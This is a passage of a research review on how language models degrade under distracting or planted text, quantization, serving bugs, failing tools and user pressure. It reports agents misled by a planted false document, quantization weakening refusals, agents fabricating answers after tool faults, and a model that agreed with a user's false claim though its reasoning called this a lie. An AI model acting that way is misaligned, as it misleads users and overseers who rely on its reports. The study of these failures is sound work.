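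This looks like a person who can no longer be bothered to check an answer, but it can happen before the model has done any work on the problem. A few hundred tokens of filler were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. Making models check again helped only a little while the filler was still there. With filler, Gemma 4 31B's score dropped from 72.7% to 67.0%. An instruction to recheck everything raised it to 68.3% with the filler still in the prompt, and to 71.8% when the researchers also removed the filler.

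Reduced checking also can't explain the whole loss in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text until it reasoned at nearly its normal length even with such text in the prompt. Its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, and to 89.8% with as many tokens of earlier, unrelated questions and answers.

### Text that contradicts the evidence

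Chroma found that one piece of similar but wrong advice in a long input could lower performance. Recent research agents are far more vulnerable to contradictions than such tests might suggest. *DRNOISE* (2026) measured how well agents answered questions from a collection of records, then added a single misleading document. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and the other three models with high initial scores lost more points. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score with the misleading document included, at 26.0%.

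When a misleading document was present, GPT-5.4 adopted its false answer on 80.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. MiMo v2.5 had almost the same initial score but did so on 96.3%, so accuracy under good conditions poorly predicted how easily a model could be misled. GPT-5.4 had lost less than two points when given 20 irrelevant rules. The tasks are very different, but the gap suggests that ignoring useless information and choosing between conflicting sources are separate skills.

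Altering evidence can also do more harm than removing it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged 80% of English claims correctly with sound evidence. Its accuracy fell to 56% with deletions targeting important evidence at a 40% level, and to 22% with misleading edits at the same level. When evidence is missing, a model can sometimes infer the answer from what remains, but altered evidence points it towards the wrong answer.

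A low score after such edits doesn't necessarily mean the model reasons worse. If someone changes Janet's 16 eggs to 20 and leaves no sign of the original number, $26 is the right answer to the altered problem. The model has failed only if it had enough information to recognise the false figure. The agents in *DRNOISE* usually had enough, because the original records were still available and they had answered correctly from those records before. An opponent can mislead an agent by planting false documents, and an honest mistake in a source could do the same.

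## Reduced numerical precision

Operators can quantize a model, which means storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits. Unlike long inputs, long tasks and distracting text, this changes the model itself. A model compressed to 3 bits is as impaired on its first question as on its millionth, and starting a fresh context does not restore the lost precision. The impairment therefore differs from fatigue, which builds up with work and recovers with rest. But quantization can affect nearly every number in a model, so it is a good test of whether a general impairment lowers all skills together.

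### Rounding a model's numbers

A model's parameters, also called weights, usually take up 16 bits each. A number stored in b bits can take 2^b values, which is 256 for 8 bits, 16 for 4 bits and 8 for 3 bits. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of these values. If the weights in a group lie between −1.05 and 1.05, evenly spaced values are 0.14 apart with 4 bits and 0.30 apart with 3. The table shows how rounding changes three weights and the sum a model would compute after multiplying them by the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

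| | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Second weight | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Third weight | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

With 8 bits, the sum would be within 0.03 of the right value. All three errors in this example happen to increase the sum. Real sums have thousands of terms, so many of the errors cancel.

One very large weight can make the grid coarser for every other weight in its group. If the group also contained a weight of 10.5, the 3-bit values would be 3 apart, and all three weights in the table would become 1.5 or −1.5. Quantization methods therefore usually give each small group of weights its own grid. The better methods also use sample text to reduce the damage. GPTQ, for example, is designed to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original, while AWQ protects the weights that most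 affect the output.

Operators can compress the weights, the activations or the KV cache. Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes for each token. The KV cache stores the numbers that attention needs from every earlier token ("keys" and "values"), so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text and can take up most of the memory in a long session, which gives operators a reason to compress it.

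### What 8, 4 and 3 bits cost

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compressed the weights of models from several families and ran more than 800 evaluations. The table shows how much of their original performance the Qwen3 models kept after compression with GPTQ, corrected for guessing.

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
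|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Reducing precision to 8 bits barely lowered scores on these tests. At 4 bits the larger models' scores fell by a few per cent, and at 3 bits they fell much more. The method matters as much as the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered retention by a median of 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding, but by only 5.9 with the best of the four methods.

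These figures are for models compressed after training. Developers can also train a model with rounded weights, so that training compensates for the rounding errors. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in a 4-bit format (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists several newer open models in low-precision formats. Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b store much of the model in 4 bits, and GLM-5.3 uses 8. Low precision is the normal condition for these models, so it should not be called an impairment.

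### Right answers that models abandon

Heavy compression makes reasoning models write more and answer fewer questions correctly. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and science. The table gives results for the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. An "abandoned" answer is one the model reached during its reasoning but did not give as its final answer.

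| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning, in tokens | Errors | Errors with an abandoned right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 |

In the worst case, 52% of the model's errors came after it had found the right answer. It then doubted the answer, tried other approaches and ended somewhere else. (The researchers sorted a sample of errors by hand and had GPT-5 sort the rest, after checking that it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time.)

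If we count every abandoned right answer as correct, the 16-bit model scores 89.4% and the AWQ version 74.8%, which shrinks the gap from 38.6 points to 14.6. By this measure, about three-fifths of the loss is in expression, meaning the model could find the answer but failed to deliver it. That is probably an overestimate, because a model that writes 23,400 tokens will pass through many candidate answers and may hit the right one without good reason to prefer it. Compression also made the model worse at finding answers, since errors of other kinds rose from 53 to 126.

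Lotfi and colleagues looked for the source of the extra doubt by running the 16-bit and AWQ versions on the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. The two versions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. The differences were also largest where the 16-bit model was already uncertain. This makes sense because a small rounding error can change which token is chosen when several have similar probabilities, but not when one is far more likely than the rest. Hesitation words are often among the candidates at such uncertain points, and choosing one can start a new line of reasoning.

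Lotfi and colleagues then discouraged hesitation by subtracting a fixed amount, at every step, from the scores of 50 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "however". The AWQ version's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, its reasoning shortened to 12,900 tokens, and the number of right answers it abandoned fell from 139 to 58. Penalizing 50 random tokens had little effect. The researchers reported the best of several penalty strengths, which inflates the result somewhat. But the same procedure raised the 16-bit model's score by only 0.2 points, so selection can't explain much of the gain.

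Only the smallest model showed this recovery. With AWQ, the 14-billion-parameter model's average score over five benchmarks fell 4 points, from 70.7% to 66.7%, and the penalty raised it only to 67.4%. The same penalty raised the model's 16-bit score to 74.1%, which widened the gap between the two versions. The 32-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points and showed a similar pattern. Hesitation explains a large share of the damage in a badly impaired small model, but these results give little reason to think it does so in larger ones.

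Producing more text did not mask the damage from reduced precision, whereas extra effort sometimes masks fatigue in people. The AWQ version of the smallest model produced four and a half times as much text as the original and still did far worse, and it improved when the researchers made it produce less.

### Long documents at low precision

Most tests of quantization use short prompts. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and on writing biographies and stories. On average, the two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than a point, and the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points.

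The losses were largest when models had to find facts in long texts, and they grew with length. At 128,000 tokens, 4-bit compression lowered the models' average score by up to 23 points. Long inputs can lower performance even at full precision, and quantization adds to that loss. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the position encoding accumulate over long distances, but they did not test this. This growth with length is the effect of quantization that most resembles the build-up of fatigue, but it depends on the amount of text in the context window, not on how long the model has been running.

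Individual results vary widely around these averages. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a fact-finding test in 26 languages, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6. Losses also tended to be greater outside English. The same method lowered scores by an average of 14 points in other widely used languages, compared with at most 4.6 in English. An operator who tested a compressed model only on short English prompts could miss most of the loss.

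On a harder test, models had to judge claims about whole books. Compression seemed to do less damage there, probably because of a floor effect. The uncompressed models averaged about 30%, and guessing would score 25%.

Some of the loss was again in expression. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies, the share of responses with no checkable claim rose from 29% at full precision to 52% with the most damaging 4-bit method. The scoring counted these responses as failures, and Mekala and colleagues attribute most of the decline on this test to them rather than to false statements.

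### Which skills survive

Zhou and colleagues found that models compressed to 3 bits retained more of their performance on commonsense questions than on reasoning or questions that require knowledge. This was true of all 25 combinations of model and compression method that they list, although the order of knowledge and reasoning varied. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compressed with GPTQ retained 89.5% of its performance on commonsense, 77.4% on knowledge and 76.5% on reasoning. At 2 bits, performance collapsed on all three.

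The researchers traced part of the difference between tasks to the activations. The rounding errors in the weights are the same for every task, but different tasks produce different activations, and some activations amplify the errors more than others. Retention also depends partly on how hard each test was to begin with, so the ranking is less certain than its consistency suggests. The ranking differs from the pattern in sleep-deprived people, whose reasoning held up best.

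Memorized text appears to be even more fragile. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested Pythia models on published lists of passages that each model can recite, giving a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether it continued with exactly the next 32. The largest model tested, with a billion parameters, recited 83.0% of the passages at 16 bits and 59.6% at 4 bits, retaining 72% of its recall. Its general ability to predict text barely changed. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next, rose only from 7.58 to 7.90, or 96% retention by Sasi's measure.

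However, a recitation counts only if all 32 tokens are right, so it behaves like a 32-step task that fails after any mistake. A retention of 72% corresponds to keeping about 99% of the original reliability on each token, since 0.99^32 is about 0.72. Perplexity is already an average per token, so Sasi's two measures are not on the same scale, and the gap between them doesn't establish that compression damages memory more than prediction. The safer conclusion is that compression degrades long exact recitation first, whatever the reason. Recitation still survives surprisingly well, and Sasi warns against relying on compression to remove private or copyrighted text from a model.

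Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, went much further and allowed each weight only three values. They divided every weight by the average size of the weights in its layer, s, and rounded the result to −1, 0 or 1:

new weight = s × round(w/s), with w/s limited to between −1 and 1

If s is 0.5, the weights 0.62, −0.26 and 0.04 become 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The researchers applied this rounding to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and trained it further so it could adapt.

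The compressed model scored 23.0% on the four-option questions of MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. But it answered "A" to 98.6% of them, so the score did not measure its knowledge. Malik and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to pick out the right answers from the model's internal representations. The classifier reached 43.8% accuracy on the original model and 26.2% on the compressed one. Unlike the abandoned answers in the smallest reasoning model, this knowledge seems to have been lost, though a simple classifier could miss information stored in a complicated form.

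Other skills declined less. On ten tests where the compressed model clearly did better than chance, it kept an average of 77.1% of the original model's score, but this figure includes lucky guesses. For example, on a two-option test of physical common sense, the compressed model scored 60.7% and the original scored 69.0%. The compressed model therefore kept 88% of the original's score, or 56% after correcting for guessing.

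The compressed model could still learn. After training on film reviews, its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones rose from 61.9% to 89.8%, or 95.6% of the original model's score after the same training. On a summarization task, it reached 79.4% of the original's score. Judging the tone of a review is easy, so these results don't show that the model could relearn the specialist knowledge it had lost. The training budget was also small, and a longer recovery period might have saved more of that knowledge.

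### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Compression can change how often a model refuses harmful requests while its other scores hold steady. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. With formats of 5 to 8 bits, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points.

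The quality measure may have missed real damage. It compares a model's wording with a reference answer, and scores rose by more than 8 points for the two compressed versions of Llama 3.2 1B that lost the most refusals. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much. Still, an operator who relied on this measure would have noticed nothing wrong.

Compressing only the KV cache can have the same effect. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) found that with a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Refusals began to fail at anywhere from 6 bits to 2 bits, depending on the model. By contrast, Llama 3.1 at 3 bits became much worse at predicting text but lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

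When quantized to 2 bits, Yi 1.5 9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%. It had become worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, which is different from becoming more willing to help with harm.

In other cases, safety and skill declined together. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed versions of small reasoning models on 60 requests written to get round refusals. With reasoning limited to 512 tokens, the share of safe answers fell from 40% to 10% at 4 bits. Scores on mathematics, science and the LSAT, a law school admission test of reading and logical reasoning, also dropped sharply. At 8 bits, safety scores fell by 3% to 7%.

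### The same model on different hosts

Anyone can download an open model, so many companies host the same one and charge for access. Each host chooses its own precision, limits and software, so these services may differ more than users expect. *compar:IA* (2026), from the French government's model-comparison site, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without saying so.

Artificial Analysis (2026) began measuring the differences in August. It runs each model on its own machines with the developer's recommended settings as a reference, then gives the hosts' versions the same tests of tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on output length scored half the reference or less in hard reasoning, because they cut the model off before it finished. On gpt-oss-120b,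 some hosts scored 22% on tool use, against 37% for the reference. Overall scores for that model ranged from 70% to 101% of the reference across 16 hosts (Artificial Analysis, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*).

Precision can be only part of the explanation, because much of gpt-oss-120b is already stored in 4 bits. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* points to prompt formatting as another cause, since a host that incorrectly converts conversations to the model's required format will at least make it worse at calling tools. Artificial Analysis also found that some hosts' versions reasoned far less than others' at the same setting. In these cases the weights may be intact, and better software would restore performance.

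In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) attribute differences between services more directly to precision. They compared 19 services for gpt-oss-120b and found that the six labelled as 8-bit or "turbo" scored 5.5 points lower in mathematics than the 13 they classed as 16-bit. But OpenAI did not release the model in 16-bit form, so this classification is doubtful. The paper also gives two figures, 9.5 and 12.5 points, for the largest gap on one mathematics test. The differences between services are probably real, but the study doesn't establish their cause.

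A host could also serve the wrong model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 96 services for open models to answer prompts such as "Name a color" with one word, then compared their answers with the typical answers of 94 models. Ninety-two services matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to offer Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. The paper also found 22 services whose answers differed reliably from those of other hosts of the same model. Their answers were not necessarily worse, and hidden instructions or reasoning settings could explain some of the differences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of its 15 services and never at three others.

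Even a single developer's products can perform differently. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest versions available through APIs, and found that API scores did not reliably predict chatbot scores. The companies generally don't disclose which model version their chatbots use, so the models may have differed.

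### Faults in serving

In August 2025, a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours. Users often complain that a model has become worse, and Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but in this case the users were right.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this and two other faults from the same weeks. One made models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code. The other came from a mismatch in numerical precision. The software computed next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but the chips ran some operations in 32. The two precisions could give different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.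 When engineers replaced an earlier workaround, they exposed a further bug that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

In a second episode, in spring 2026, three changes to the coding product caused six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One of them changed how much the model reasoned, but none changed the model itself or its numerical precision. Each change affected different users at different times, so the symptoms seemed to have no pattern.

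The third fault of 2025 was the easiest to mistake for fatigue. Anthropic's system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long contexts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine load-balancing change later raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users repeatedly received worse answers, even in short conversations.

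## Failing tools

When a tool fails, the model and the hardware that runs it are unchanged. An agent with a broken tool usually completes fewer tasks, but that doesn't necessarily mean its skills have declined.

### How a tool call fails

The model can judge a tool's condition only from the text of its reply. That reply can arrive late or never, or it can be an error message such as "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable". It can also look normal but be wrong, as when a weather service asked about Beijing returns a forecast for Tokyo, a stock list shows −5 items, or a database returns only half the rows. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls a fault "loud" if it produces an error message and "quiet" if it doesn't.

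The right response also depends on how long the fault lasts. A fault can be transient, intermittent (it comes and goes) or permanent. Repeating the call usually gets past a transient fault. A permanent fault remains until someone repairs the tool, so the agent has to find another method or report the problem.

Researchers study these failures through fault injection. They put software between the agent and its tools, replace selected tool replies with faulty ones, and compare the results with fault-free runs of the same tasks. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison but alters the agent's requests, inserting a wrong value in a valid format.

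A wrong answer after a quiet fault can be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true value before the agent acts on the false one, only afterward, or not at all. If the false value is plausible and nothing available to the agent contradicts it, believing it is weak evidence of poor skill. Believing an impossible value, such as a stock of −5 items, is stronger evidence.

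### MCP-Injector

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to inject faults in the same proportions as people report them. Their software, MCP-Injector, works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects and used a language model to classify them. About a quarter of the threads described failures, and the researchers used these to weight the injected faults.

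Permanent faults received 91.3% of the weight, including 65.6% for permanent error messages. People are more likely to report persistent faults than temporary ones, so these weights don't show how often tools fail in ordinary use. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a stress test. A permanent fault affected every tool call for the rest of the run, so most agents that encountered a fault probably never received a usable reply.

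The study tested two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three agent frameworks (software that runs the agent's loop). Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with it installed but inactive, and with it injecting faults. There were 1,350 runs in total, graded by another language model. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with MCP-Injector inactive to 3.23 with faults, so the agents retained 40% of their score.

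Agents still finished 93% of the runs with faults, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes. The grading also penalized some sensible behaviour. One agent scored 0 after telling the user that its map search was unavailable and offering to try another approach. Another did unit conversions from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.3. Agents skipped their tools in this way almost as often without faults (21 of 450 runs) as with them (27 runs).

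The losses varied greatly between tasks. Scores fell by 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do without help, and by 97% on a task about current trends in video games, which needs live data. This variation probably reflects how much each task depends on its tools, rather than which skills are most fragile.

Scores were no lower in runs with more faults. This differs from fatigue, which builds up, but most runs had a permanent fault from the first call, so there was little chance for scores to decline gradually.

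The larger model retained an estimated 1 percentage point or so less of its clean score than the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −39 to 37 points, wide enough to include a large advantage for either model. Both models also come from one family, so the result is weak evidence on whether scale helps in general.

The choice of framework may matter too. After a failed call, agents in one framework tried a different tool 68% of the time. Agents in the other two did so 33% of the time, and more often stopped calling tools and answered. LangChain, one of those two, retained somewhat more of its score than the other two frameworks, but the statistical evidence was borderline.

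### Noticing, changing plan and recovering

An agent that fails after a fault may have missed it, noticed it but kept to the same plan, or tried a new plan that didn't work. Kraishan measured each of these separately in 1,920 trials, in which six models did 24 tasks with simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In the trials with faults, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a call because a parameter had been renamed, or returned a false value. Some false values were numbers that Kraishan had changed by 20% to 60%.

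A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated services ended in the same state as in a run without faults by the same model.

| Condition | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
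| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| False value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated loud faults as problems in 91.3% of trials overall, compared with 58.8% for quiet ones. But they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. If we correct for these false alarms as we would for guessing, agents noticed about 88% of loud faults and 44% of quiet ones. Agents may not have had a fair chance to notice every false value, because a share price that is 20% too high can look ordinary.

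The final column needs a baseline of reruns because two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure with a timeout was 59.6%, so a timeout did little or no measurable harm. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. False values also had little effect on this measure, but it does not detect errors that leave every service's state unchanged, such as reporting a false bank balance to the user.

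Kraishan attributes the effect of a missing tool to a loss that retrying cannot fix. But the paper also says that each fault occurs only once and that later calls work normally. If the tool did come back, some agents may have failed because they relied on the error message and never tried the tool again.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered no better. Kraishan judged noticing by what an agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a fault and changed its next action without mentioning the fault would count as having missed it. This could explain part of the pattern. Only the Qwen pair showed clear differences on both measures when each pair was considered separately.

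### Whether warnings help

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools. They designed the quiet faults to be detectable by common sense alone. For example, a tool might return a negative price, or report ten items but list only two. The table shows success rates with the ordinary prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and explained how to handle them.

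| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Loud, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Loud, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Quiet, transient | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Quiet, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude retained 64% of its score after a loud, transient fault and less than 8% after a quiet one. The warning recovered nearly all of the loss from loud, transient faults, so Claude must already have been able to handle them. The gains on permanent faults are harder to interpret because some of those tasks had no alternative method, and agents succeeded on them by stopping and reporting the problem, as the warning had told them to do.

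Kraishan tried a shorter instruction, asking agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. It made no clear difference to how often they noticed faults. That test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning. The ToolMaze prompt also gave much more specific advice, such as checking that values make sense.

Even a specific warning may not help an agent that doesn't know what to do next. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) wrote software that learns regularities from normal runs, such as prices always being positive, and adds a notice when a tool's reply breaks one. The notice describes the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults, these notices raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list of tools.

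The agents could already call every tool on that list, but often didn't use them to recover until the notice pointed them out.

Increasing model size also seems to improve recovery from faults less than it improves performance on ordinary tasks. Across six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success without faults, but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery rate. The models came from several companies and differed in more than size, so this is only a rough comparison.

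### Invented answers

An agent that lacks the data it needs can say so or give an answer anyway. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents do each. In their November study, four models worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases, into which they injected nine types of fault. They sorted 2,100 runs into correct answers, honest failures and "fabrications", in which the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

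The share of runs that ended in fabrication ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% of the time compared with 68%) but fabricated more than three times as often. The main results don't compare these rates with those from the clean runs, so the faults may not have caused all of the errors.

Partial data led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received only half the rows in a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had. When agents lacked permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure.

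Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply caused this difference by keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned.

| Reply from the tool | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

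A partial answer therefore did more harm than no answer. Altered evidence can mislead a model more than missing evidence in fact-checking, too.

Repeated failure did not seem to make agents more likely to invent answers, so the results don't support comparing fabrication to a worker giving up after many failed attempts. When a fault was permanent, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, and in 7.0% of runs with three or more. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of persistence, because partial data doesn't visibly fail, so runs with partial data nearly always fall into the low-retry group. When the system refused access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often agents retried.

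When Kaynar and colleagues switched off the models' written step-by-step reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% and the share of correct answers stayed almost unchanged. Kraishan instead compared a reasoning mode or model with an ordinary counterpart, and measured whether they noticed faults, not whether their final answers were true. Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer faults therefore does not necessarily contradict Kaynar's result.

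Telling agents never to invent data lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall, but it didn't help with partial data, probably because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar weakness with outdated data. They asked five agents for India's current population and supplied the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three agents reported it as current, while the other two gave a newer figure of about 1.43 billion.

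### Delivering the same error differently

The position of an error message in the conversation can change what an agent does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), another November study, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a transient error appeared in the tool's reply, where the harness normally puts it, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. When the researchers removed the failed call from the record and described the error in a note after the user's request, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

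Removing the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop and tell the user about an error that no retry could fix, even when the note told them what to do. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 95% of cases with the ordinary message, but in only 2% with the failed call removed. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

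Woo and colleagues then built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, it raised success after loud faults by 14.2 points in small models and 10.5 points in larger ones. The notes also contained advice, for example that repeating the call should work, so the position of the message accounts for only part of the improvement.

The same software had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. This is not very surprising, because timeouts and renamed parameters had barely lowered recovery on those tasks, and the software gave no advice about missing tools.

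In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With ordinary error messages, Qwen3-8B wrote a file of invented results in two of six runs, and Qwen3-32B did so in three of six. With the new notes, neither model invented results, and both reported the problem every time.

### Impaired agent or impaired surroundings

A rested surgeon with a broken instrument may do no better than an exhausted surgeon with a good one, though the first needs a new instrument and the second needs sleep. Similarly, we can't tell from an AI's lower success rate whether its tools are failing or its capabilities have degraded.

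Failing tools also make it harder to apply the definition of degradation as a fall in performance on the same task. If a tool disappears, the agent has to find another way to do its job, which is a new task, and sometimes no other way exists. Part of the drop in performance then comes from the missing tool and part from how well the agent copes.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with working tools and 40% after one tool disappears. Its retention is 50%. But if 30% of the tasks it used to complete are now impossible, the highest score it could get is 56%. The missing tool then accounts for 24 of the 40 lost percentage points, and poor coping accounts for the other 16. Retention is 40/56, or 71%, when measured against the highest possible score.

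Iannillo and colleagues did not estimate what was still possible with their faults present, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 came from lost resources and how much from poor coping. Lost resources probably account for much of it, since most of the faults were permanent error messages that affected every tool. ToolMaze gives better evidence of poor coping, because many of its tasks had alternative tools and because warnings improved the results.

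Kaynar and colleagues came closest to replacing the surgeon's instrument. In their main experiment, agents could not change the permissions on a file that they were unable to read. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. DeepSeek had the skill to finish the work and had lacked only access. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 0% to 4.2%, so access was not its main problem. (An operator may have denied access on purpose, in which case the agent should not override the denial.)

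Retrying can replace a missing reply from a tool, but quiet faults such as outdated data require a different remedy, because the agent has to recognise them first. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to a Llama agent, its success after timeouts rose from 3 cases in 10 to all 10. With outdated data, it succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases in 10, whichever remedy they tried.

A fresh context often helps after a long session, but it cannot repair a broken tool. Even if it removes a false value from the record, the agent will receive the same value again if the tool is still faulty. Long tasks accumulate errors even when every tool works, so an operator who sees an agent fail late in a job needs to check the tools before blaming the length of the task.

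## Adversarial pressure

Adversarial pressure is input from someone who wants the model to perform worse or give in, whereas tools mostly fail by accident. It includes input from users who sincerely believe something false and keep pressing the model to agree.

Pressure can make a model less accurate, or less willing to give an answer it still has. In one conversation, a simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and held to this for several turns, but agreed with the user on turn 12. Before that reply, it wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. The model still had the correct information, but a grader who saw only the reply would have marked it as an ordinary error.

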